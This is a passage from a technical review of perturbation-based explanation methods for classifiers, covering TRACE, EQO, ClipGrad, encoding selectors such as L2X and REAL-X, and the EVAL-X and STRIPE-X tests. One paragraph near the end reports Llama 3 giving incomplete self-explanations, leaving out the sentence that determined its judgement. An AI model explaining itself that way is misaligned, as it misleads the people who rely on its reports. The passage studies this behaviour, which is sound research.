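Even an approximation is hard to guarantee. *Tight Algorithm and Hardness for Submodular Linear Ordering* (Abboud and Schwartz, 2026) studies algorithms that can only query the function on chosen sets, as an explainer queries a model. No such algorithm with a polynomial number of queries can guarantee a sum within a factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of items. This holds even if the function has diminishing returns, which a classifier need not have. These are worst-case results, though, and a real classifier with a real photograph may be much easier.

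### Greedy search and simulated annealing

Wang and Wang use two search procedures. For the deletion score, greedy search removes the patch whose absence lowers the output most at each step. For the insertion score, it fills the ranking from the bottom, removing the patch whose absence leaves the output highest. With 49 patches, this takes 1,225 runs of the model. Greedy search finds the optimum if the patches' contributions simply add up. Wang and Wang write that it does not apply to the difference between the two scores, but Zhou and Shah's beam search builds rankings for that difference, one word at a time.

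Their main procedure is simulated annealing, which changes a complete ranking instead of building one. It starts from a random ranking, swaps two randomly chosen patches and computes the new score. If the score improves, the search keeps the swap. If the score gets worse by $\Delta$, the search still keeps the swap with probability

$$\exp(-\Delta/T).$$

The temperature $T$ starts at 0.1 when the output is a probability, and is multiplied by 0.999 after each step. Early on, the search often accepts a worse ranking, which lets it leave a local optimum. After 5,000 steps, the temperature is below 1 per cent of its starting value and the search accepts almost only improvements.

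Swapping any two patches worked better than moves borrowed from the travelling salesman problem, such as reversing a stretch of the route. Given the same 200 seconds per image, annealing beat a genetic algorithm, tabu search and hill climbing. Hill climbing, which accepts only improvements, came second, and Wang and Wang suggest the problem may have few local optima.

### A bound from every subset of 16 patches

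To see how close the search comes to the optimum, Wang and Wang cut images into only 16 patches. There are about $2 \times 10^{13}$ rankings of 16 patches but only 65,536 subsets, so a program can run the model on every subset. For each number $k$ they looked for the $k$ patches whose removal lowers the output most. Averaging these lowest outputs gives a bound that no ranking can beat, where $N$ is the set of all patches:

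$$\mathrm{Del}(\text{found}) \ge \mathrm{Del}(\text{best}) \ge \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\min_{|S|=k} f(\omega(x,N\setminus S)).$$

The best set of features to remove at one size need not contain the best set at a smaller size, so the bound may lie below every achievable score. In the three-feature model, the lowest outputs after removing zero, one, two and three features are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The bound is their average, 0.475, but the best ranking has a deletion score of 0.525.

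On the real images, the curves from annealing almost matched the bound for both deletion and insertion, with greedy search slightly behind. Annealing had therefore found nearly optimal rankings. The result also implies that, at least for one classifier and 16 large patches, one ranking could nearly match the best set of patches of every size, which Møller and colleagues need for their monotonicity condition.

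For 16 patches, a program could compute the exact optimum from the same 65,536 outputs, although Wang and Wang consider it infeasible. The lowest sum of outputs when removing the patches in a set $S$ one at a time is the output without $S$ plus the smallest of the lowest sums for the subsets of $S$ with one patch fewer. The program would compute these sums from the smallest sets to the largest and find the best ranking without running the model again.

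No such check is possible with 49 patches, which have more than $5 \times 10^{14}$ subsets. The score rose from 29.83 after 1,000 steps to 31.69 after 5,000, and was still rising when the search stopped. The true optimum may be higher, so the figures for TRACE may understate but cannot overstate how far other methods fall short.

### The comparison on six networks

Wang and Wang compared TRACE with eight existing methods on six ImageNet classifiers, replacing removed patches with black, average colour or blur. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for black replacement. IBA stands for Information Bottleneck Attribution.

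| Classifier | TRACE | Best existing method | Extremal perturbations | Their place among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.69 | Grad-CAM, 16.24 | 13.41 | 5th |
| VGG-16 | 31.25 | IBA, 18.77 | 15.63 | 5th |
| AlexNet | 21.83 | IBA, 8.13 | 7.63 | 2nd |
| GoogLeNet | 28.13 | Grad-CAM, 14.31 | 11.98 | 5th |
| MobileNetV3 | 33.86 | Grad-CAM, 16.78 | 11.08 | 3rd |
| DenseNet-161 | 35.25 | Grad-CAM, 19.82 | 17.04 | 5th |

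These figures are sums over the 50 points of each curve. For ResNet-18, the average gap between the insertion and deletion curves is about 0.63 for TRACE, 0.32 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for extremal perturbations. Since a random ranking has an average gap of zero, Grad-CAM gets about halfway from chance to the best known ranking.

The pattern was similar for the other two operators. Across all 18 combinations of classifier and operator, TRACE scored 1.7 to 2.7 times as high as the best existing method. Extremal perturbations never came first and came fifth of eight in 12 combinations. Grad-CAM, which needs one backward pass through the network and no search, was the best existing method in 12 of the 18.

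On ResNet-18, extremal perturbations took 29 seconds per image and scored 13.41. Greedy search took 0.66 seconds and scored 27.09, even though it optimised only the insertion score, so a lack of computing time does not explain the lower score of extremal perturbations. The full annealing search took 200 seconds. These results suggest that optimising the score directly gives a large advantage over other methods, which a method that optimises a similar objective may not share.

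Part of TRACE's lead comes from raising the classifier's output above its original level. On the first 200 images of the ImageNet validation set, the output rose substantially as the evaluator removed the patches that TRACE ranked lowest. Every point above the original output adds to the score, but an explanation of that output does not have to show how to exceed it. Some of the gap between Grad-CAM and TRACE may therefore reflect how strongly a search can raise the output, rather than how badly Grad-CAM explains the original output.

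### The same question for text

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found in *Normalized AOPC* that the best possible comprehensiveness score for a text classifier depends heavily on the model. On short restaurant and business reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the limit for the first but poor for the second.

The limit varies even when the explanation is perfect. Edin and colleagues give the example of two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. One has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. For a linear model the correct attributions are known, and here they are the weights themselves. Ranking the inputs by them gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input. (Edin and colleagues leave the unaltered input out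 of the average.)

They therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking reaches for that model and text:

$$\mathrm{Comp}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{Comp} - \mathrm{Comp}_{\min}}{\mathrm{Comp}_{\max} - \mathrm{Comp}_{\min}}.$$

Every ranking was tried for texts of up to 12 words, and a beam search modelled on Zhou and Shah's was used for longer ones. On longer reviews, DecompX, the best of eight attribution methods, scored 0.75 with a BERT model but only 0.44 with a RoBERTa model. The 0.44 is a weak result because zero on this scale is the score of the worst possible ranking, not a random one.

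A beam search that keeps too few candidates can distort these figures. Five candidates were enough for most of the data, but models trained on news articles needed 1,000 before the limits stopped changing. Edin and colleagues suspect that some groups of words affect these models' output only when they are removed together. A narrow search would miss those groups, set the upper limit too low and make existing methods look closer to the best score than they are.

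### Why a mask method can lose on a score it resembles

A mask search and a deletion or insertion score both reward finding the right region, but extremal perturbations optimise one area at a time, while the scores average over every area. A binary mask also separates the kept pixels from the rest without ordering the pixels within each group. In the three-feature model, the best single feature to keep is A or B. A mask that keeps A does not determine whether B or C comes next, and the insertion score is 0.60 with one order and 0.65 with the other.

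For the pointing game, which needs a single highest point, Fong and colleagues added up masks of four different sizes and smoothed the sum. On PASCAL VOC, the largest mask covered 20 per cent of the image. If the smaller masks lie inside it, the pixels in the remaining 80 per cent are unranked, except near the mask's edge, where the smoothing ranks them.

Adding up masks causes another problem when the best regions are not nested, which can happen because the method optimises each area independently. In the deletion game for the three-feature model, the best single feature to remove is C and the best pair is A and B. Adding these two masks gives all three features the same score, so the resulting map does not rank them.

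The smoothness requirement also excludes rankings that might score well. TRACE can rank patches from opposite corners of the image consecutively, while a smooth mask favours connected regions. Qi and colleagues found that I-GOS reached a better deletion score without its roughness penalty, a similar restriction.

Extremal perturbations probably don't rank low mainly because the test removes parts of the image differently from the way the method does. The method uses blur, and when the test also used blur, the method's score on ResNet-18 rose from 13.41 to 14.98. But Grad-CAM's score rose too, to 17.38, and extremal perturbations stayed fifth. Fong and colleagues also maximise the logit, the raw class score before the network converts it into a probability. When Wang and Wang measured logits under blur, extremal perturbations were still fifth, although the blur may have differed in strength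 from the one used in the search.

Small mismatches between how a ranking is tuned and how it is scored can still lower its score considerably. On ResNet-18, when Wang and Wang measured probabilities, the TRACE ranking tuned to logits scored 24.98, against 31.69 for the ranking tuned to probabilities. The model, images and patches were the same, so changing only the form of the output lowered the score by about a fifth.

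Finally, the search may stop at a poor solution. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Fong and Vedaldi's mask method lost to Grad-CAM on both scores when the masks were coarse:

| Classifier and mask size | Score | Fong and Vedaldi | Grad-CAM | I-GOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 14×14 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.175 | 0.153 | 0.121 |
| VGG19, 14×14 | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.565 | 0.594 | 0.639 |
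| ResNet50, 7×7 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| ResNet50, 7×7 | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.600 | 0.652 | 0.663 |

Fong and Vedaldi's method differs from I-GOS mainly in how it searches, so its weaker search is a likely reason it scored worse than I-GOS. At full resolution it still beat the other older methods on deletion, scoring 0.047 on ResNet50 against 0.091 for integrated gradients and 0.120 for RISE. With 50,000 pixels to choose from, even an imperfect search can find damaging combinations that a method without a search would miss.

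Matching the objective more closely to the score also helps. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the insertion score on 7 by 7 masks rose from 66 to 73 per cent when the same group added the insertion score to the objective in iGOS++.

Newer comparisons on vision transformers are similarly mixed. In the removal test by Trędowicz and colleagues, their own mask method came first on both transformers, while extremal perturbations were joint fifth of ten on one and fifth of nine on the other. Extremal perturbations did worse when the evaluator kept only the top 10 per cent of the pixels and estimated the rest from them. The class probability was 23.7 per cent on one transformer and 26.2 per cent on the other, higher only than with SmoothGrad, a method that averages noisy gradients. This is a poor result for a method designed to find small sufficient regions,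 though its regions were sufficient when the rest of the picture was blurred, not when it was estimated.

### What the best rankings reveal about the score

The rankings found by TRACE also reveal weaknesses in the score itself. For a picture of a crane, Wang and Wang turned the best rankings into heatmaps with 16, 49 and 196 patches. The maps became noisier as the patches got smaller, especially when the search optimised only the deletion score. With 16 patches, even the map from the deletion-only search highlighted meaningful parts of the picture.

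Wang and Wang's explanation is that small patches easily produce out-of-distribution inputs. To test this, they removed patches at random, without any ranking, and varied the patch size from a single pixel to 32 by 32 pixels. For the same share of the image removed, the classifier's confidence fell faster with smaller patches. Blacking out patches and blurring them also had more similar effects as the patches grew. Wang and Wang attribute the faster fall almost entirely to out-of-distribution inputs. This may go too far, because scattered black pixels damage every part of an object at once, while a single large patch leaves most parts untouched.

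They recommend removing large patches instead of single pixels. This makes the explanation coarse, since 49 patches cannot trace the thin legs that I-GOS found in its picture of a daddy longlegs. They add that with large patches the choice of replacement hardly matters. The best scores for ResNet-18 were close, at 31.69 for black, 32.51 for average colour and 33.84 for blur, but those for AlexNet ranged from 21.83 to 26.78. Even when the best scores are similar, the rankings that achieve them may differ.

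For the order of removal, Wang and Wang prefer the difference between insertion and deletion scores, then the insertion score alone, and advise great care with the deletion score alone. A search can lower the deletion score through anything that confuses the classifier, including a broken-looking image, so rankings tuned only to deletion did very badly on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* had recommended deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image. That argument suits maps made without a search, but a search can look for the few early removals that do the most damage. The insertion score is also vulnerable, as the all-black images in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* showed.

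### An explanation and a warning

One conclusion Wang and Wang draw from TRACE is that it is the "principled explanation" for feature deletion, which other methods only approximate, and that it could help with debugging models and in clinical practice. In support, they trained two classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matched the type of bird in 99.9% of the first classifier's training pictures, while all combinations were equally common in the second's. For a waterbird photographed by the water, the ranking for the first classifier kept the coastline until the end, and the ranking for the second kept the bird's wings. Wang and Wang had good reason to expect this difference, which makes it better evidence than a high score. But they illustrate it with a single picture and do not test whether Grad-CAM would have shown the same.

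The TRACE paper overstates what a doctor could learn from the map. It says that if TRACE highlights an area of a medical image, masking that area will change the prediction and preserving it will not. The best score guarantees neither, as the ranking A, B, C showed in the three-feature model.

Another of their examples shows that a best-scoring ranking can be hard to interpret. In a picture of a snake, TRACE kept a small bump on the ground until the last few steps. Wang and Wang suggest that the classifier mistook the bump for part of the snake. That is possible, but the search would also keep the bump, with the same score, if the bump raised the classifier's output only once most of the picture was black.

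Wang and Wang also warn that every measure has an explanation that does best on it, so researchers who adopt a measure should look at that explanation and ask, "is that the desired explanation?" This is close to Zhou and Shah's duality of definition and evaluation, which they see as a reason to optimise the measure. Wang and Wang also see it as a reason to doubt the measure.

The two conclusions are compatible if the first is only about the effect of deletion. TRACE then gives a nearly optimal answer to a narrow question, and the warning applies to anyone who wants to know more. However, Wang and Wang's advice goes beyond that question. They treat the noise in maps from small patches as a fault in the test and recommend larger patches. This means they judge the optimum by a standard that the score does not contain, because if the best-scoring ranking were the right explanation by definition,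 a noisy map would be the right explanation for small patches.

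## Whether a score-maximising mask shows the evidence the model used

Wang and Wang found that the best-scoring rankings became noisier as the patches got smaller. So a search over many small patches may raise the score through something other than the evidence in the picture. Researchers have documented two ways this can happen. A mask can form a pattern that the model responds to regardless of what the picture shows, and a network trained to select features can encode the answer in which features it selects, even if the features themselves carry almost no information.

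### Masks that trigger the model

The 2017 artefacts showed that a mask can destroy a class score without covering the object. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a mask can also produce a class that is not in the picture. They point out that searching for a mask closely resembles an adversarial attack, since both follow gradients to alter an image until the network's output changes. Their masks had a separate value for each colour channel of each pixel, and the removal operator faded colours to grey. The search could therefore move every colour value to any level between the original and grey.

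In their test, Wagner and colleagues searched each of 1,000 ImageNet images for evidence of the class that the classifier considered least likely. A sound explainer should find none and return an almost empty mask. The search started from a fully grey picture and had no penalty on mask size. With each of four classifiers, it found a mask for every image that made the classifier predict the absent class. In one example, the classifier labelled a masked photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a limousine with a probability of 1.

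Their remedy limits neuron activations during the search. If a neuron has the value 2 on the original image, its value on the masked image should be between 0 and 2. When a neuron is outside its range, the program discards the part of the gradient that passes through it. This filter reduced the success rate to zero on three classifiers and to 0.2 per cent on VGG16. The filter does not need a coarse grid or a smoothness penalty, so the masks could stay detailed. They also had good deletion scores, 0.064 on ResNet50 compared with 0.108 for RISE, so a method can guard against such artefacts and still score well.

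Wagner and colleagues also checked one of their explanations without a mask. The masks had preserved the yellow colour of school buses but mostly the edges of minivans. When the researchers swapped the colour channels of whole images, only 8.3 per cent of 42 school bus images kept their label, against 83.3 per cent of 21 minivan images. The samples are small, but the result supports what the masks showed, because no pattern in a mask could have caused it.

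### Ensemble Quantile Optimization

Zhang and McMillan, in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, asked what happens when a search pursues the insertion score itself with no safeguards. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five masks that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the image. For a mask $m_a$ that should keep the share $a$ of the $L$ pixels, it minimises

$$-f(\omega(x,m_a)) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_u m_{a,u} - aL\Big|,$$

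where $f$ is the logit of the predicted class and $\beta$ is 0.1. The first term rewards a high class score and the second penalises a mask of the wrong size.

The program begins with the smallest mask and takes 100 optimisation steps for each size. To get from one mask to the next, it can only add to the mask values, up to a maximum of 1, so a pixel never becomes less visible as the kept area grows. Extremal perturbations have no such rule. EQO then averages its five masks to produce the attribution map:

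$$M_u = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a} m_{a,u}.$$

A pixel that all five masks keep fully has the value 1, and a pixel that appears only in the two largest masks has the value 0.4. The masks are soft during the search, but the test uses only the ranking and restores each pixel fully. The search also uses a new random background colour at every step so that the masks cannot adapt to one background, while the test uses a single fixed colour.

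Zhang and McMillan compared EQO with 11 existing methods on 3,000 ImageNet images per classifier. FG-VCE, a method designed to explain confusions between similar classes, scored best of the 11 on insertion.

| Method | ResNet50, insertion (higher is better) | ResNet50, deletion (lower is better) | VGG16, insertion | VGG16, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO without safeguards | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.729 | 0.185 |
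| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 | 0.487 | 0.114 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.473 | 0.130 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.431 | 0.103 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.039 |

EQO had by far the best insertion score but the worst deletion score on both classifiers. Its maps also did not look like explanations. In a sample of 100, the largest connected area contained an average of 2.4 per cent of the highlighted pixels.

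The poor deletion score and the scattered maps do not prove that EQO exploited artefacts. The three-feature model has no artefacts, yet the ranking with the best insertion score also had the worst deletion score. A network might also actually use scattered details. Zhang and McMillan therefore ran two further tests, one on images without any evidence and one on the network's internal computation.

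### Drawing a class on a black image

The search can make a classifier predict almost any class from an all-black image because the removal operator replaces pixels with grey. Each mask value selects a shade between black and grey, and about 50,000 such values are enough to draw a picture. If the operator replaced pixels with black instead, the mask would have no effect.

Zhang and McMillan ran the search 999 times on each classifier, once for every ImageNet class except the one the classifier already predicted for the unaltered black image. A trial succeeded if the classifier ranked the requested class first. On five convolutional networks, the success rate ranged from 92.8 per cent for AlexNet to 100 per cent for ConvNeXt-Tiny. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, it was 99.5 per cent.

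A black image contains no evidence for a goldfish or a truck, so the pattern in the mask must have produced the prediction. However, the test is better evidence of what the search can do than of why EQO scored 0.849 in the benchmark, because the patterns on the black images could use many shades of grey, while the benchmark evaluator either shows or replaces each pixel. A hard mask can still form shapes, such as an oval that a classifier may label as a balloon, but the black-image test does not measure how often this happens.

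### Switching off the channels behind the original prediction

The second test uses the hard ranking from the benchmark. A convolutional network's late layers consist of channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of feature across the image. The last block of VGG16 has 512 channels and that of ResNet50 has 2,048. For each image, the test has these steps:

1. Record the class probability for the original image.
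2. Switch off the channel whose loss lowers this probability the most, by setting it to zero. Repeat this until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
3. Keep these channels switched off and run the whole insertion test again with each method's map.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one. The result, $\rho$, is the share of the score that survives.

If a map raises the output through the features behind the original prediction, its score should fall sharply. Existing methods with reasonably high insertion scores retained between 36 and 46 per cent of their score. EQO retained 79 per cent on VGG16 and 82 per cent on ResNet50.

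As a control, Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of randomly chosen channels in VGG16, and the insertion scores of all methods stayed within 1 per cent of their original values. The drop for the other methods in the main experiment therefore comes from losing the particular channels switched off there, not just from damage to the network. EQO also had the highest ratio at all three layers and all three stopping points they tried on VGG16, and on a data set of bird photographs.

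Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, because the masked image reaches the same output through a different internal computation. Multiplying EQO's insertion score on ResNet50 by the share that remained with the channels switched off gives a rough estimate of the average output, about 0.70. The complete photograph has an output of at most 0.5 with the same channels switched off, because of how the experimenters chose them. On average, then, the other channels must have supported the class more strongly, or its rivals less strongly, for the partly hidden photographs than for the complete ones.

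The original channels may still have been contributing, since the search may have added support from other channels. A comparison of the activations in ResNet50's last block also suggests this. The mean squared error between EQO's activations and the original ones was 1.494, much higher than for any other method (the next highest was 0.817, for integrated gradients). But their overall pattern, measured by cosine similarity, was closer to the original (0.592) than that of integrated gradients (0.485) or the plain gradient (0.546). On this network, EQO differed from the other methods more in the size of its deviations than in their direction.

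The test cannot prove that a map is faithful. Every insertion test alters the network's internal state by hiding parts of the image, and no value of $\rho$ marks the point where this becomes a problem. Setting channels to zero can itself put the network into an unnatural state, but setting them to their average instead sometimes gave ratios above 1, which are hard to interpret.

On the vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan used a much weaker version of the test, masking image patches instead of channels. The share that survived was 45 per cent for EQO and 47 per cent for AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers that does not search for a mask. By this test alone, EQO would look no worse than an ordinary method. The evidence against it on the transformer comes from the black images and from the activations of the last attention layer, which were further from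 the original than those of any other method compared.

### ClipGrad and what it costs

ClipGrad extends the idea behind the filter of Wagner and colleagues. Let $h$ be a neuron's value on the original image, $\tilde h$ its value on the masked image, and $g$ the gradient of the search's objective with respect to $\tilde h$. A step of gradient descent tends to raise $\tilde h$ if $g$ is negative and lower it if $g$ is positive. In its strict form, ClipGrad replaces $g$ with

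$$\tilde g = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \le 0 \text{ and } \tilde h > h,\\ 0 & \text{if } g > 0 \text{ and } \tilde h \le h,\\ g & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a neuron has the value 2 on the original image and 3 on the masked image, the search may therefore lower it towards 2 but gets no signal to raise it further. The filter of Wagner and colleagues would discard both signals. A looser form of ClipGrad blocks only increases in neurons that were inactive on the original image. Both forms leave the network itself unchanged and affect only the direction of the search. The results for ResNet50 were:

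| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of insertion score that survives | Black images that produced the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO without safeguards | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% | 97.1% |
| EQO with loose ClipGrad | 0.626 | 0.093 | 46% | 0.1% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% | 0.1% |
| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 | 46% | not tested |

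ClipGrad almost eliminated the predictions from black images and brought the channel test back to the normal range. It also improved the deletion score, even though the search still optimised only insertion. But EQO's lead over FG-VCE on insertion shrank from 0.283 to 0.060 with the loose filter and to 0.024 with the strict one. Over 90 per cent of the lead therefore depended on changes that the strict filter discourages. This difference does not measure exactly how much artefacts contributed, because any restriction makes a high score harder to reach and some of the discouraged changes may have been harmless. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the strict version had a lower insertion score (0.513) than both Grad-CAM (0.588) and RISE (0.541).

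A developer who ran only the channel test would miss the problem with another version of the filter, which blocks a neuron from falling further below its original value but lets it rise freely. On VGG16, this version kept only 42 per cent of its insertion score in the channel test, much like an ordinary method. But it produced the requested class from 95.2 per cent of the black images.

Zhang and McMillan's choice of checks raises the circularity objection again. ClipGrad is designed to keep activations close to their original values, so its maps can be expected to do well when they measure that closeness. They acknowledge this and rely on the channel test as more independent evidence, because the search does not use the list of channels to switch off.

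Zhang and McMillan have shown the effect for only a few removal operators. On 500 images with VGG16, they used the same operator for the search and the test. With a constant colour, EQO scored 0.682 and the strict version scored 0.487. With blur, the scores were 0.888 and 0.628, so blur did not remove the advantage of the unrestricted search. They suggest that operators that produce more realistic images, such as the one in ROAD, might limit rerouting, but they did not test this.

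### Selectors that encode the answer

Some developers train a new model to judge the features an explainer selects, so the explainer does not need to trigger an existing model. L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) each train two networks together. A selector picks a few features from the whole input, and a predictor predicts the class from those features alone. Training rewards both networks when the predictor is right, and the developers present the selected features as the explanation.

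The two networks can succeed by developing a code. Suppose that they have to classify film reviews, and that the selector may keep one word:

| Review | Class | Word kept | Position of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was superb | positive | The | first |
| The film was dreadful | negative | film | second |

The selector receives the whole review, so it can classify it. It then keeps the first word of a positive review and the second word of a negative one. The predictor learns that a visible first word means "positive" and a visible second word means "negative". The predictor is always right, although the word it receives, "The" or "film", reveals nothing in itself about the reviewer's opinion.

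Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that the training objective rewards using the selection of features as a code for the class. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises larger selections, then the best solution selects at most one feature. The size penalty, which developers include to keep explanations short, therefore favours such a code over real evidence.

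The problem appears when L2X is applied to MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A single selected pixel can be in any of 784 positions, far more than enough for its position to signal one of ten digits. With one pixel, L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy, close to the 97.8 per cent of a network that received the whole image. The brightness alone of a single pixel could not support such accuracy.

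A subtler form of encoding leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call such a feature a control-flow feature, and give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means a heart scan is informative. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image and then show only that image, so the reader doesn't learn that the choice depended on troponin.

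### Tests for encoding

Jethani and colleagues propose a test, EVAL-X, that evaluates the selections with a separate network trained on inputs whose features are hidden at random. The pattern of visible features is then unrelated to the class, so the network cannot learn to infer the class from it. When this network predicted the class from L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0 to 11.4 per cent, about the level of guessing. *Don't be fooled* (2023) extends this kind of test to attribution maps, for example by showing the evaluator only the top 1, 5 or 10 per cent of features.

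Jethani and colleagues also built a method, REAL-X, from the test. Its predictor learns from random selections of features, and its selector has to find features that help this predictor. On MNIST, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8 per cent with its own predictor and 86.7 per cent under EVAL-X. On synthetic data with a known control-flow feature, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. When two radiologists ranked explanations of 50 chest X-rays, they almost always put REAL-X's first. But REAL-X uses the same kind of predictor as EVAL-X, which partly explains its good result under EVAL-X.

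Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem exactly. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 if the explainer selected exactly this set. An explanation encodes if, for selections that occur with positive probability, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once $x_v$ is known:

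$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v.$$

Someone who knows the values of the selected features could predict the label better if they also knew that the explainer had selected those features.

Their example has three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ in 90 per cent of cases. If $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ in 90 per cent of cases. An explainer that may show one feature shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. Suppose that it shows $a=1$. Without knowing $c$, the probability that the label is 1 is

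$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7,$$

because half of the time the label depends on $b$, which is unknown. But the explainer shows $a$ only if $c$ is 1, so someone who knows its rule can raise the probability to 0.9. The increase from 0.7 to 0.9 comes from the choice of feature, and the explanation hides the reason for it.

EVAL-X handles this example only in part. It scores a selection by the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, based on the visible values alone:

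| What the explainer shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ together with whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | no | −0.33 |
| Whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters, without $c$ | yes | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | no | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | no | −0.69 |

The explanation that reveals $c$ scores best. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if the explainer may show only one feature, it cannot give the best explanation, and the encoding one scores highest among those allowed. Size limits are common in practice because people want short explanations.

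Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for encoding from the score and call the result STRIPE-X. The penalty is 20 times the information that the selection itself adds about the label (the conditional mutual information between $y$ and $E_v$ given $x_v$). In the example, the selection adds about 0.10 units of information, so the penalty lowers the encoding explanation's score from −0.44 to about −2.5. The other three scores do not change. With a large enough multiplier, STRIPE-X ranks any explanation that doesn't encode above one that does, provided that its networks estimate the probabilities well.

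STRIPE-X detected encoding in REAL-X itself. The test used pictures divided into four patches. The label came from the animal in either the upper or lower right-hand patch, depending on the colour of the left-hand patches. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it picked the relevant animal and left out the colour in every image. This is consistent with its perfect record on the made-up data of Jethani and colleagues, because there it could select several features.

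Language models that explain their own answers can do the same. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, and to list all the words it had based its judgement on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. In over 70 per cent of cases, the model listed the correct adjective but left out the final sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective was correct.

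### What a fixed classifier can decode

Most deletion and insertion tests use the original classifier, which its developers trained before any explainer existed. Whether such a code can work depends on how the network that judges the selection was trained:

| Network that judges the selection | Selections in its training data | Can it learn an arbitrary code? |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, as in deletion and insertion tests | none | no |
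| Predictor trained together with the selector, as in L2X | the selector's own | yes |
| Classifier retrained on the masked inputs, as in the ROAR test | the selector's own | yes |
| EVAL-X | random | no |

The original classifier was never trained to connect a visible first word with a positive review, so receiving only "The" or only "film" gives it no basis for telling the two reviews apart. Methods that search against a fixed classifier, including Zhou and Shah's beam search, MDA, AHA and Ra-NEM, therefore cannot use L2X's trick. ROAR retrains the classifier to address out-of-distribution inputs, but this gives the classifier a chance to learn the code.

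However, a search can look for patterns that a fixed classifier already responds to, so the classifier does not have to learn them. The masks that produced a limousine prediction or a class prediction on a black image worked this way.

A selector can also choose features whose ordinary meaning points to the right answer. Puli and colleagues describe a reviewer who had a terrible day and found the film "not great". A selector can use "not great" to identify the review as negative, then show only "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review. A fixed classifier would probably predict a negative review from "terrible", although the word describes the day and not the film. Hsia and colleagues show that EVAL-X has the same weakness. For film reviews, they selected words by how strongly each one is associated with the predicted label, and used nothing else from the model. With ten selected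 words, accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7 per cent, high enough for the selection to pass as a genuine explanation.

A control-flow feature is a partial exception, because a complete ranking can reveal it even when a single selected feature does not. Take the case $a=1$, $b=0$ and $c=1$ from the example above, and suppose the classifier outputs the correct probability given the visible features. The best of the six rankings in the insertion test is $a$, $c$, $b$, which produces the outputs 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. Placing $c$ second raises the insertion score because the score covers every number of visible features, including two. A real classifier may respond less sensibly to missing features, but the example shows that optimising the whole curve can be safer than optimising one small selection.

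### Why the search did less harm on short texts

These results look much worse for score-maximising methods than those of Zhou and Shah, whose noise test on text found at most slight overfitting. The number of possible masks probably explains much of the difference. There are $2^{19}$, or about half a million, ways to keep or remove the words of a 19-word sentence. For the 50,176 pixels of an ordinary ImageNet picture, there are $2^{50176}$, a number with more than 15,000 digits, even if the mask has no intermediate values.

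Removing parts of the input also affects text and images differently. Removing words can change a text's meaning, for example by turning "not good" into "good", but it leaves the remaining words intact and cannot create new ones. Pixels have little meaning on their own, and a mask can arrange them into edges and textures that the original picture did not contain. The noise in Wang and Wang's rankings of small patches fits this explanation.

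The studies also used different models, search procedures and removal operators, so the number of features may not be the only cause. Zhou and Shah's search tried whole words without using gradients, whereas EQO used the gradient of the output to adjust all its mask values at once. Zhou and Shah's mild result also may not hold for long documents, where a search has more words to choose from.

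## Whether the advantage survives a change of removal operator or measure

If a search's advantage comes from how the model reacts to one kind of masked input, that advantage should shrink when an evaluator masks the input differently. A held-out test checks for this by using a removal operator, measure or model that the search did not use. In an early check of this kind, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) found that masks made using blur also lowered the class score under flat colour and noise, but they did not test rival methods.

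### Ra-NEM under three operators

Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM, their network trained on the insertion score, with two other methods on the ConvNeXt classifier, using three removal operators. The figures are insertion minus deletion scores:

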